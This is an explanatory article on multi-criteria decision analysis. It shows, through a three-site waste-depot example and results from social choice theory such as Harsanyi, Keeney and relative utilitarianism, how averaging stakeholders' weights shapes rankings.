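# Multi-criteria decision analysis with weights averaged across stakeholders: how the aggregation rule shapes the ranking

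## How the ranking is calculated

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for ranking alternatives that differ in several respects, such as price, safety and effect on the landscape. In its most common form, an analyst scores every alternative on every criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, and adds up the products for each alternative. The alternative with the highest total ranks first. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published the first complete account of the method in 1976, according to *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials from the Department for Communities and Local Government. Analysts have since used it to compare sites for nuclear waste, threats to animal health and categories of food that might carry disease.

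Such decisions usually affect several people or organisations (the stakeholders), who rarely want the same weights. Analysts commonly average the weights that stakeholders give to each criterion and use these means to rank the alternatives. Whether the ranking is meaningful depends on how they obtained the scores and the weights.

### Alternatives, criteria and scores

Suppose a council must choose one of three sites, A, B and C, for a waste depot. The council's criteria for comparing these alternatives are construction cost, the safety of people who live nearby and damage to the environment. Building the depot would cost £34 million at A, £38 million at B and £46 million at C.

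Pounds, accidents and hectares of wetland cannot be added together, so the analyst uses a rule called a value function to convert each measurement into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is always better. The simplest value function for cost is a straight line. If £50 million scores 0 and £30 million scores 100, each £200,000 saved adds one point, and the three sites score 80, 60 and 20.

Equal gaps in score have to stand for equal gaps in how much people care, so scoring performance on a straight line assumes that equal improvements matter equally. Often a gain matters less to people who already have plenty. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024), written for the British civil service, gives the example of a crisis-response centre where raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from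 180 to 200 adds only about 10. To find the shape of the curve, the analyst asks for midpoints. For the depot, the analyst would ask which cost lies halfway in value between £50 million and £30 million, so that the council would care as much about getting from £50 million down to that cost as about getting from there to £30 million. That cost scores 50. Two more midpoints give the costs that score 25 and 75, and the analyst draws a line through the points. Where nobody has a measurement, stakeholders can rate the alternatives directly. This is quicker but less rigorous, because it mixes how well an alternative performs with how much people like that performance.

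On a local scale, the worst alternative on each criterion scores 0 and the best scores 100. The Department for Communities and Local Government uses a local scale in its teaching example, in which a family chooses among seven toasters. The £18 toaster scores 100 for price and the £30 toaster scores 0. The ends of a fixed, or global, scale do not depend on which alternatives are on the list. The department suggests setting 0 at the lowest acceptable performance and 100 at the best feasible performance.

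The depot example uses fixed scales. The council's ceiling is £50 million, nobody could build such a depot for less than £30 million, and no site on the list reaches either figure. On a local scale A would score 100 for cost and C would score 0, and a new site could shift those scores and even the order of the old sites. On the fixed scales the scores are these:

| Site | Cost | Safety | Environment |
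|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 90 |

The first column is cost, which the Government Analysis Function advises analysts to keep out of the weighted criteria and compare with total benefit afterwards. The Jones family includes price among the weighted criteria, and so does the depot example, because the arithmetic is the same for any criterion.

### What a weight measures

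The total value of an alternative *a* is

V(a) = w₁ × s₁(a) + w₂ × s₂(a) + … + wₙ × sₙ(a)

where s₁(a) is the score of *a* on criterion 1, w₁ is the weight of that criterion, and so on through all *n* criteria. One stakeholder's weights sum to 1. This is the additive model.

A weight is a rate of exchange between one criterion's scale and another's. Most people read it as a measure of a criterion's importance, which Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, calls the most common mistake in asking for weights. A stakeholder who gives cost a weight of 0.6 and environment a weight of 0.1 would trade one point of cost for six points of environment. A point of cost is £200,000, so a point of environment is worth about £33,000 to this stakeholder. It is worth £1.6 million to a stakeholder who gives cost a weight of 0.1 and environment a weight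 of 0.8.

A weight is a rate of exchange between criteria, so it has to change when the units change. Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Decision Models*, give the example of a student buying a second-hand sports car. If he multiplies the raw acceleration times by a weight and then switches from seconds to minutes, he has to multiply that weight by 60 to keep the same preferences. Asking people how important a criterion is, without mentioning its scale, therefore cannot produce usable weights. Dias, Silva and Alçada-Almeida, in *Multi-criteria Environmental Performance Assessment with an Additive Model*, compare money and trees. If the same rise in score stands for a billion dollars on one criterion and ten trees on the other, money should get the larger weight. If it stands for a thousand dollars and a thousand trees, money should probably get the smaller one, even though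 nobody's view of money or trees has changed.

In the depot example, a mismatch between weights and scales can reverse a stakeholder's ranking. Stakeholder 2 gives cost 0.5, safety 0.3 and environment 0.2, and on the scores above prefers A to B by 59 points to 57. If the analyst moves the bottom of the cost scale from £50 million to £70 million, the sites' cost scores become 90, 80 and 60. A hundred points of cost now cover £40 million instead of £20 million, so the weight on cost should double relative to the others. With that correction, A stays ahead of B. If the stakeholder repeats the old weights because cost is "as important as before", B beats A by 67 to 64, even though neither the sites nor the stakeholder's opinions have changed.

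Swing weighting is the standard way to avoid this. The analyst asks the stakeholder to imagine a site that costs £50 million and is as unsafe and as damaging as the scales allow, then to choose the one criterion they would most like to move from the bottom of its scale to the top. That move, or swing, gets 100 points, and the stakeholder scores the other swings relative to it. Someone who thinks the full swing in safety matters 60% as much as the full swing in cost, and the full swing in environment 40% as much, gives scores of 100 for cost, 60 for safety and 40 for environment. Dividing each score by their sum, 200, gives stakeholder 2's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

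Montibeller used a version of this to rank low-moisture foods for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and World Health Organization. For the criteria about how people consume the food, the experts ranked and then scored imaginary food categories against a category with every impact at its lowest level. Each category they scored had one impact at its highest level and all the others at their lowest.

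A criterion on which the alternatives barely differ should have little effect on the choice among them, so it can get a low swing weight even if people consider it important in general. Fred Jones, the father in the toaster example, cares most about even toasting. His daughter points out that every toaster on the shortlist has one of the top two ratings for evenness, so the swing is small, and the family gives it 15 points out of 100 against 30 for price. Whether people can make such judgements reliably is an empirical question.

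### The three sites worked through

Three stakeholders accept the scores in the table above and disagree only about the weights. For stakeholder 1, site A's total is 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 65. The same calculation gives the other totals.

| | Weights (cost, safety, environment) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 65 | 57 | 33 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 59 | 57 | 40 |
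| Stakeholder 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 29 | 59 | 78 |
| Mean weights | 0.400, 0.233, 0.367 | 51.0 | 57.7 | 50.3 |

Only the differences between totals are meaningful, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Stakeholder 1's totals of 65 for A and 33 for C do not mean that A is twice as good as C.

B ranks first under the mean weights, although no stakeholder ranks it first. Two of the three stakeholders rank A first, and the third ranks it last. B beats A because stakeholder 3 scores it 30 points higher, while stakeholders 1 and 2 score it only 8 and 2 points lower. The net difference of 20 points, divided by three, gives B's 6.7-point lead over A in the bottom row.

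The same calculation works for every pair of sites, because with common scores the total from the mean weights always equals the mean of the individual totals. For site B the individual totals are 57, 57 and 59, whose average is 57.7. The proof takes one line. Write w_kj for the weight that stakeholder *k* gives to criterion *j*, and let there be K stakeholders. Then

Σⱼ [(1/K) Σₖ w_kj] × sⱼ(a) = (1/K) Σₖ [Σⱼ w_kj × sⱼ(a)] = (1/K) Σₖ Vₖ(a)

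The left side scores the alternative using the mean weights. The right side scores it using each stakeholder's weights and then averages the totals. The two are equal because sⱼ(a) is the same for every stakeholder, so the order of the sums doesn't matter. If stakeholders also disagree about the scores, the two procedures can give different rankings.

With common scores, an analyst who averages weights is adding up the three stakeholders' satisfaction and treating a point of one person's total as equal to a point of another's, though the analyst may think of it only as finding a middle opinion about cost and environment. This is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that a gain to one person is larger or smaller than a gain to another. In the depot case, it sets stakeholder 3's gain of 30 points against the 10 points that the other two lose between them. In the swing weighting, each stakeholder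 compared swings only with their own other swings, and nobody was asked whether those points are the same size. Certain axioms still lead to an average, but the comparison between people has to come from outside the weights.

Averaging the stakeholders' weights gives a different rate of exchange between money and environment than averaging their individual rates. The three stakeholders value a point on the environment criterion at about £33,000, £80,000 and £1.6 million, which gives a mean of about £571,000. The mean weights imply a value of about £183,000.

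### Official advice on differing weights

The procedure recommended by the British Department for Communities and Local Government sets weights through discussion, with no averaging step. The group first agrees which criterion has the biggest swing and gives it a weight of 100. For each other criterion, participants write down a weight without talking, and the facilitator records the spread on a flip chart. Those with the highest and lowest weights explain their reasons, and a general discussion follows. A few participants, usually the decision maker or their representatives, then settle the weight. If the group cannot agree, the department suggests carrying two or more sets of weights forward in parallel, since people who disagree about weights may still agree on an alternative. In the depot case, for example, Stakeholders 1 and 2 have different weights but identical rankings.

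The Government Analysis Function advises building consensus and, if that fails, suggests representing the variation in preferences in the model and its results. In the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), the facilitator notes any unresolved differences and tests them at the end by recalculating with other weights. In its worked example, raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60%, with small cuts elsewhere, lowers the leading alternative from 85 points to 82.5 and raises its rival from 78.5 to 83, which puts the rival ahead.

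The *Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's rules for appraising public spending, allows MCDA with swing weighting for cutting down a long list of alternatives, with an expert facilitator, but recommends against any use of simple scoring and weighting. ACT Treasury's *Appendix A. Supplementary technical guidelines*, from the Australian Capital Territory, recommends giving criteria a relative importance instead of a numerical weight. This avoids averaging, but it also leaves no stated rate for trading one criterion off against another that anyone could challenge.

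The Department for Communities and Local Government calls the choice of whose preferences should count ultimately political. It comes closest to endorsing an average when it suggests, as a broadly satisfactory aim, that the analysis should reflect the informed preferences of people as a whole, so far as analysts can measure and average them. There is also a practical case for averaging, since a mean at least gives a timid participant the same say as a loud one. Montibeller counts managing group dynamics and group biases as an extra difficulty of workshops compared with combining preferences mathematically.

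### Where choices enter

Site B's victory depends on choices about the scales, the weights, the rule for combining criteria and the rule for combining people.

The choice of scale affects the ranking, though it is easy to overlook because it looks technical. If the analyst stretches the cost scale to £70 million and all three stakeholders repeat their old weights, the mean weights stay the same but C comes first, with 66.3 points to B's 65.7. Swing weights protect against this only if the stakeholders can see the actual ends of the scales when they answer, because setting the scales afterwards in effect changes the weights.

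Adding up weighted scores lets a high score on one criterion compensate for a low score on another. For stakeholder 3, C's 90 for environment more than makes up for its 20 for cost. Adding scores also requires that preferences on one criterion do not depend on performance on another, a condition that analysts call mutual preference independence. A diner's choice of wine usually fails this condition because it depends on the main dish. Where a very poor score on one criterion should be decisive, the Department for Communities and Local Government suggests rejecting alternatives with such scores before the calculation, or using a formula that multiplies scores as well as adding them. A council that refused any site scoring below 30 on any criterion would reject A and C, leaving only B.

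The plain mean is not the only way to combine stakeholders. If each stakeholder had one vote for a favourite, A would win by two to one. An analyst can also keep the average but give stakeholders unequal shares, which multiply their totals. Averaging the weights with these shares still gives the same result as averaging the totals with them. If stakeholders 1 and 2 have equal shares and stakeholder 3 has the rest, B ranks first when stakeholder 3's share is between one seventh and about 52%. The council builds at A below that range and at C above it.

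## The axioms that lead to an average

When stakeholders share the same scores, averaging their weights ranks the options the same way as adding up their totals. A group could instead count votes, protect whoever would do worst, or defer to one expert. The best-known argument for adding came from the economist John Harsanyi, who started from how people choose between gambles.

### Harsanyi's theorem

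We can measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another by offering them gambles. Suppose their worst outcome has a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. If they are indifferent between getting a third outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 0.6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

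Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that the preferences of each member of a group, and of the group itself, satisfy the axioms of expected utility. He also assumed a version of the Pareto condition: if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

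Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with two people dividing fruit, and the same steps work with bare numbers. Write U(0.6, 0.3) for the group's utility when the first person's utility is 0.6 and the second person's is 0.3, and set U(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives (0.6, 0.3) and tails gives (0, 0). In the other, heads gives (0.6, 0) and tails gives (0, 0.3). Either way the first person has an even chance of 0.6 and the second an even chance of 0.3. Both are indifferent, so the group must be indifferent, and its expected utilities must be equal. Cancelling the halves leaves

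U(0.6, 0.3) = U(0.6, 0) + U(0, 0.3)

The next step deals with each person separately. The first person is indifferent between 0.6 for certain and a 60% chance of 1, because that is what a utility of 0.6 means. The second person gets 0 in both cases and doesn't mind. So the group is indifferent too, and U(0.6, 0) = 0.6 × U(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to the second person. Calling U(1, 0) the first person's share, k₁, and U(0, 1) the second person's share, k₂, gives

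U(0.6, 0.3) = 0.6 × k₁ + 0.3 × k₂

The addition comes from expected values, which are probability-weighted sums, and the Pareto condition extends this additive form from individuals to the group. Under a stronger Pareto condition, where the group also prefers an alternative that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, every individual's share is positive.

The proof requires that one person's utility can change while everyone else's stays the same, which Harsanyi relied on in 1955 without stating it. This condition often fails in multi-criteria analysis. If twelve residents judge sites by the same three criteria, for example, no resident's total can change without changing someone else's. According to *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024), the group's utility is still a weighted sum in such cases, but the shares are no longer unique. Many different sets of shares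 for the twelve residents would produce the same group weights and ranking.

A bigger gap is that Harsanyi proved that the shares exist but not what they are. The unit of a person's utility is arbitrary. If the analyst measures the first person's utility from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, that person's share falls to a tenth of its previous value and the ranking stays the same. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer equal shares. Harsanyi thought a rational group must act as if it compared its members' gains, much as a rational gambler must act as if they had probabilities in mind. Philosophers still dispute whether the theorem presupposes such comparisons, implies them or does neither.

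Amartya Sen objected that these utilities need not measure how well off anyone is. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a combined utility of about 4.5, while a pair with 10 and 0 have about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. A sum of utilities can therefore favour equality of well-being if people dislike risk. The totals in the depot example come from questions about equal steps in value that involve no gambles, so they can differ from the utilities of a stakeholder who dislikes risk. Harsanyi's proof covers only the utilities.

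### Keeney's two theorems

Ralph Keeney, one of the founders of multi-criteria analysis, reached the same sum from another direction. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, rewrote Arrow's conditions for utilities, which show strength of preference as well as order:

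1. There are at least two people and two alternatives, and the rule produces group utilities whatever the members' utilities are.
2. If the group prefers one alternative to another, it still does after some members' utilities for the preferred alternative rise and nothing else changes.
3. Dropping an alternative leaves the group's utilities for the others the same, apart from a change of unit or zero point.
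4. For any two alternatives, some set of members' utilities would lead the group to prefer the first.
5. Nobody is a dictator, whose preference the group follows whatever the others want.

Under Keeney's first theorem, which covers alternatives whose outcomes are certain, the group can use any function that rises with the utilities of at least two members and never falls when anyone's utility rises. In the depot example, the council could divide each stakeholder's total by 100, raise it to the fourth power and add the results. This rule is odd because it greatly favours anyone who is very satisfied, but it meets all five conditions. It gives C 0.41, B 0.33 and A 0.31, so C beats the site that wins under the mean weights.

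Keeney's second theorem covers alternatives with uncertain outcomes, where only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities satisfies his conditions. No member's weight can be negative, and at least two must be positive. Keeney acknowledged that the result's strength comes mainly from how he set up the problem, with the group's preferences depending only on each member's expected utility. Two gambles that give every member the same expected utility must then be equally good for the group, which is Harsanyi's premise.

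The fifth condition is a weak safeguard, because even a member with a 98% share does not count as a dictator. The others can still prevail when they care a lot and that member hardly cares. In *A Note on a Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, Dias and Sarabando (2012) propose stronger versions that cap one person's influence. In *Information levels in additive group decision models under incomplete information*, Vetschera, Dias and Sarabando (2013) express the cap as a limit on the members' shares.

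A council choosing among three known sites faces no gambles, so Keeney's second theorem doesn't directly apply to it. An older theorem by Fleming, for groups of at least three, gives a sum without using probabilities. Kirkwood (1972) describes it in *Decision Analysis Incorporating Preferences of Groups*, an MIT thesis that Keeney supervised. Its main condition is that when everyone except two people is indifferent, the group's preference depends only on those two. The group's preferences can then be written as a sum of one function per member. These functions are specially constructed, so the theorem does not justify adding up whatever totals the stakeholders already have.

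Disagreement about facts causes a different problem, because stakeholders who assign different probabilities to a flood will calculate expected utility differently. Two of them may favour the same site for opposite reasons, one because she expects the flood and the other because he doesn't. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) cites Philippe Mongin's proof that a group in this position cannot both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise an expected utility of its own. Under the two Pareto conditions in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), a group can respect all its members' preferences only if they share a single set of probabilities. Stakeholders who accept common scores have usually settled such questions or left them to experts.

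### Fairness and the product form

Keeney gives an example in which a weighted sum may leave out something the group cares about. In one gamble, a coin toss determines which of two people gets their best outcome, with a utility of 1, and which gets their worst, with a utility of 0. In the other, the toss determines whether both get their best outcome or both get their worst. Each person has an expected utility of 0.5 in both gambles, so any weighted sum ranks the gambles equally. But Keeney writes that a group might well prefer the second because it treats both people alike.

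Kirkwood used the same pair of gambles against Harsanyi's Pareto condition. He thought that some groups would prefer one gamble and some the other, but that many would not be indifferent. Keeney and Kirkwood (1975), in *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions*, then proved that certain conditions restrict the group's function to special forms. Kirkwood's thesis shows how this works. He assumes that when a gamble affects only one person, the group shares that person's preferences, and that when outcomes differ only for two people, the group's ranking ignores how well the others are doing. The group's function must then be either a weighted sum or a product. For two people whom the group treats alike, the product form is

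U = [(1 + c × u₁)(1 + c × u₂) − 1] / [(1 + c)² − 1]

The decision maker can determine *c* with one comparison between a certain outcome, in which one person has a utility of 1 and the other has 0, and a gamble that gives both people 1 with probability *p* and both people 0 otherwise. If *p* is the probability that makes the two options equally good, then *c* = (1 − 2*p*)/*p*. If *p* is a half, *c* is zero and the formula becomes the plain average. If *p* is a quarter, *c* is 2 and the formula becomes (u₁ + u₂)/4 + u₁u₂/2. Keeney's fair gamble then has a group utility of 0.5, and the other gamble has 0.25.

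The product matters for averaging because an analyst can't calculate it from the mean weights. Three stakeholders' totals might be 58, 58 and 58 for one site and 87, 87 and 0 for another. Both means are 58, so an analyst using mean weights has to rate the sites equally. A group that cares how satisfaction is spread needs each stakeholder's total. The depot ranking happens to stay the same under the product when *c* is 2 for all three stakeholders. B still comes first, partly because its totals are almost the same for everyone.

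### How one compromise fixes the shares

The theorems don't determine the stakeholders' shares, so the group must find them itself. In *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, Baucells and Sarin (2002, published 2003) show how a group can do this by bargaining over weights, which is more familiar to stakeholders than comparing utilities. They assume that each stakeholder uses an additive model and, in the simplest case, that everyone accepts common scores.

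They replace the Pareto condition with an Extended Pareto Rule, which applies to subgroups as well as individuals. If two subgroups with no members in common both prefer one alternative to another, then the two subgroups combined prefer it as well. If the rule holds and every pair of people can form a complete joint preference, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. With common scores, it follows that the group's weight on each criterion is the average of the individual weights, with each person counting according to their share:

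group weight on criterion j = k₁ × w₁ⱼ + k₂ × w₂ⱼ + … + k_K × w_Kⱼ

where the shares add up to 1. This is the closest that the axioms come to supporting the practice of averaging weights, and it supports the plain mean only if the shares are equal. Baucells and Sarin add that the result also holds for choices without uncertainty, provided that differences in a person's totals measure strength of preference. For scores and swing weights of the kind in the depot example, that is the intended reading.

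The shares come from compromises between pairs of stakeholders. In the depot example, stakeholder 1 gives cost a weight of 0.6 and stakeholder 3 gives it 0.1. Suppose they settle on 0.3 as a pair. That is 60% of the way from stakeholder 1's weight to stakeholder 3's, so stakeholder 1 has a 40% share in the pair and stakeholder 3 has 60%. Applying the same shares to the other criteria gives the pair a weight of 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18 for safety and 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52 for environment.

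If the pair compromise separately on safety, their joint weights can contradict a preference they share. Suppose they choose weights of 0.3 for cost, 0.45 for environment and 0.25 for safety, and site X scores 30 points more than site Y on cost, 5 more on environment and 50 fewer on safety. Stakeholder 1 prefers X by 3.5 points and stakeholder 3 prefers it by 2, but the joint weights put Y ahead by 1.25. Any combination of weights that isn't an average of the two individual sets leads to a contradiction of this sort for some two possible sites. Baucells and Sarin make the same point with lotteries over sums of money.

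For a larger group, the pairs only need to form a chain that connects everybody, so a group of *n* people needs *n* − 1 compromises. The comparisons then multiply like currency exchange rates. Baucells and Sarin give an example with four people and three criteria:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.286 |
| Person 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.429 |
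| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.071 |
| Person 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.214 |
| Group weights | 0.214 | 0.414 | 0.371 | |
| Plain mean | 0.200 | 0.425 | 0.375 | |

Persons 1 and 2 settle on 0.22 for criterion 1, which is 60% of the way from person 1's weight to person 2's, so person 2 counts one and a half times as much as person 1. Persons 1 and 3 settle on 0.12 for criterion 1, a fifth of the way from person 1's weight to person 3's, so person 3 counts a quarter as much as person 1. Persons 3 and 4 prefer to discuss criterion 3 and settle on 0.25, three quarters of the way from person 3's weight to person 4's, so person 4 counts three times as much as person 3. The relative shares are therefore 1, 1.5, 0.25 and 0.75, and dividing each by their sum, 3.5, gives the last column. Persons 2 and 4 never negotiate with each other, but the other agreements imply that person 2 counts twice as much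 as person 4.

The group weights are close to the plain mean, although one person's share is six times another's. This is a coincidence of these particular weights, so an analyst has to check how much unequal shares change the group weights.

The method's weak point is that it infers comparisons between people from their compromises. Person 3 gets a share of 7% because both negotiations ended near the other person's weight. Perhaps person 3 had little at stake, or was just being polite. A stubborn negotiator gets a larger share whatever their stake. Baucells and Sarin recommend showing each pair all the weights and rankings that their compromise implies, so that they can revise it, and collecting more agreements than the theory needs as a check. They report that when one company was choosing a new product, having a vice president present made it much easier for the marketing and research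 departments to agree on weights.

### What equal shares assume

Most analysts who average weights skip the bargaining and give every stakeholder the same share. Each stakeholder's weights sum to 1, so a site that scored 0 on every criterion would total 0 for everyone, and one that scored 100 on every criterion would total 100. Equal shares therefore treat the move from the worst imaginable site to the best as worth the same to every stakeholder.

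That may be far from the truth. Someone who lives beside the wetland may care much more about the depot's location than a taxpayer across the county. If the full move matters three times as much to stakeholder 3 as to each of the others, the shares become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Stakeholder 3's share is then above the range in which B wins, and C beats B by 61.4 points to 58.2.

Making each stakeholder's weights sum to 1 before averaging is also a choice, which assumes that all the swings together are worth the same to everyone. An analyst could instead average the raw swing-weighting points and then divide by their sum. Because each stakeholder's favourite swing gets 100 points, this would assume that those favourite swings are all worth the same. In the depot example, stakeholder 3's share would fall from a third to about a quarter, because stakeholder 3 puts nearly everything on one criterion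 and so has the fewest points in total. B would still win, but its lead over A would shrink from 6.7 points to 4.1.

A group that wants to make the comparison openly has to decide who makes it. Keeney distinguishes a "benevolent dictator", an outside decision maker who weighs other people's interests, from a group whose members must agree on the shares themselves. Both have to judge whether it is better to move stakeholder 1 or stakeholder 3 from the worst outcome to the best. If they choose stakeholder 3, they then judge how far up the scale stakeholder 3 would have to go to match the full move for stakeholder 1. If halfway is enough, stakeholder 3's share is twice stakeholder 1's. Keeney admits that these judgements are difficult, and that a group whose members can't agree on them can't use the model as he intended.

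Kirkwood adds that even a perfect comparison of strength of preference would not determine the shares. In his example, a host has one pot and must serve two guests the same drink. The host might know exactly how much each guest likes coffee and still consider only one guest's taste, because that guest is his employer. A share combines a judgement about what someone has at stake with a judgement about how much their view should count. A council that gives a large share to residents near a site could be making either judgement, and it would help the residents to know which.

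Harsanyi proposed a way to make the comparison impartially. An observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone affected, with that person's tastes and circumstances, and chooses the option they would prefer. This amounts to averaging everyone's utilities after putting them on a scale the observer chooses. Different observers might choose different scales. Harsanyi assumed they would all choose the same one, an assumption that *Fair Utilitarianism* describes as much disputed.

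### The case for and against a common range

Relative utilitarianism, a rule economists have studied, needs no such observer. It sets each person's worst alternative to 0 and their best to 1, then adds up the results. On a scale from 1 to 10, Kirkwood's first guest rates coffee 6, tea 4 and hot chocolate 3, while the second rates hot chocolate 8, tea 7 and coffee 6. Coffee has the highest raw total, 12 against 11 for each of the others, but the host can't tell whether a 6 means the same to both guests. Rescaling each guest's ratings to run from 0 to 1 leaves coffee and hot chocolate tied at 1 point, with tea at 0.83. Making each stakeholder's weights sum to 1 similarly puts their scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 are the scores of imaginary sites that are worst and best on every criterion.

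Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weakened Arrow's conditions, chiefly by allowing the group to take account of how strong people's preferences are. They proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weaker conditions. Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. If two people disagree about two gambles, their preferences are equally strong on the 0–1 scale, and everyone else is indifferent, then the group must be indifferent too. The shares must therefore be equal, because unequal shares would favour one of the two people.

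There are also practical reasons to normalize. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, observes that most formulas for combining utilities make sense only if the utilities are on a common scale. A common range also keeps stakeholders from gaining influence by declaring every swing enormously important, because dividing by the sum cancels the exaggeration. An official without good evidence about who has more at stake can also defend equal shares more easily than a guess.

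However, a common range hides real differences in what people have at stake. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who described this as an ethical principle that science cannot demonstrate. Their axiom therefore requires treating a gain to one person as equal to a gain to another, without establishing that the gains are equal.

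How much the common range hides about the size of each person's stake depends on which outcomes set its ends. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example with five children. Under plan x, four healthy children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. Under plan y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the range covers only these two plans, each child's preferred plan counts as 1 and the other as 0, so x wins by four points to one. If it also includes outcomes in which one of the healthy children dies, losing one toy counts for almost nothing, and y wins easily. Peitler and Schlag derive both versions of the rule from slightly different axioms. One version scales utilities to the alternatives on the current list, and the other scales them to every possible alternative.

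The depot shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The sites' totals span 32 points for stakeholder 1, 19 for stakeholder 2 and 49 for stakeholder 3. If the analyst rescaled each stakeholder's totals so that the worst of the three sites scored 0 and the best 100, B would still win. But stakeholder 2, who has the least to gain or lose from the choice, would get about half the influence, and stakeholder 3, who has the most, would get about a fifth. Weights on fixed scales avoid this particular distortion, provided the scales are wide enough to cover what each stakeholder stands to lose.

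## Arithmetic mean, geometric mean and differing scores

The theorems of Harsanyi and of Baucells and Sarin lead to an arithmetic mean, with equal or unequal shares. Many analysts take a geometric mean instead. For each criterion they multiply the K stakeholders' weights and take the Kth root, then divide the results by their sum so that the group's weights add to 1. The arithmetic mean of 1 and 9 is 5, which differs from each by 4, while their geometric mean is 3, which is three times the smaller number and a third of the larger.

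### Weights as ratios

Only the ratios between a stakeholder's weights affect that stakeholder's ranking. If a stakeholder multiplies every weight by ten, every site's total rises tenfold and the order stays the same. But the arithmetic mean of several stakeholders' weights also depends on how large each stakeholder's weights are.

Suppose one stakeholder thinks the full swing in environment matters four times as much as the full swing in cost, and another thinks the reverse. If each person's weights sum to 1, their weights on environment are 0.8 and 0.2, and the arithmetic mean is 0.5. If the analyst instead sets the weight on cost to 1 for both people, their weights on environment are 4 and 0.25, with an arithmetic mean of 2.125. Dividing by the total weight of 3.125 gives environment 0.68. Setting the weight on environment to 1 would give cost 0.68. The geometric mean of 4 and 0.25 is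 1, so environment gets 0.5 whichever criterion's weight is set to 1.

The same thing happens in the depot example, where the stakeholders' values for a point of environment average about £571,000. An analyst could just as well ask how many points of environment each stakeholder would give up to save a pound, average the answers, and convert the result back into pounds per point. That gives about £70,000. The geometric mean is about £162,000 whichever way the question is asked.

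This argument matters most in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed. People compare the criteria two at a time and state how many times more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. They compare the alternatives on each criterion in the same way, and the analyst calculates weights and scores from the tables of answers.

Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, cite a proof by János Aczél and Saaty that only the geometric mean of such answers meets three conditions. If everyone gives the same answer, the group gives it too. If everyone judges one ratio to be *t* times as large as another, so does the group. If the group thinks cost is twice as important as environment, it must think environment is half as important as cost. The arithmetic mean fails the last condition.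 If one person answers 4 and another answers 1/4, it makes cost 2.125 times as important as environment, and environment 2.125 times as important as cost.

Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei (2023), in *Unveiling and Unraveling Aggregation and Dispersion Fallacies in Group MCDM*, use statistics to reach the same mean. They treat weights as compositional data, which are sets of positive numbers that carry information only through their ratios. For each pair of criteria, they take the logarithm of each person's ratio, average the logarithms and convert the averages back into weights. The result is the normalised geometric mean, and they conclude that analysts should stop using the arithmetic mean. They apply the method to an example with five people and four criteria, and then to the weights that 148 airline passengers gave to five aspects of baggage handling. The table also includes the depot.

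| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Five people | 0.253, 0.389, 0.277, 0.081 | 0.260, 0.405, 0.269, 0.066 |
| 148 passengers | 0.140, 0.346, 0.229, 0.152, 0.134 | 0.138, 0.350, 0.235, 0.153, 0.125 |
| Depot | 0.400, 0.233, 0.367 | 0.403, 0.270, 0.327 |

In each row, both means put the criteria in the same order, and no weight differs by more than 0.04. Mohammadi and colleagues call the five-person results considerably different, but neither of their data sets includes alternatives to rank, so neither shows a decision changing. At the depot, the geometric weights give B 57.3 points, A 52.3 and C 48.3, the same order as before.

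Another of their proposals also averages logarithms, but it changes the weights much more because it gives people less influence the further their weights lie from everyone else's. Among the passengers, Mohammadi and colleagues found that it gave almost no influence to seven people, most of whom had weighted empathy or tangibles far above reliability, and the weight on reliability rose from 0.350 to 0.446. They recommend it where the majority's opinion matters more than equal influence. In a dispute over a depot, it could discount the views of the person who lives beside the wetland, if that person's weights are unusual.

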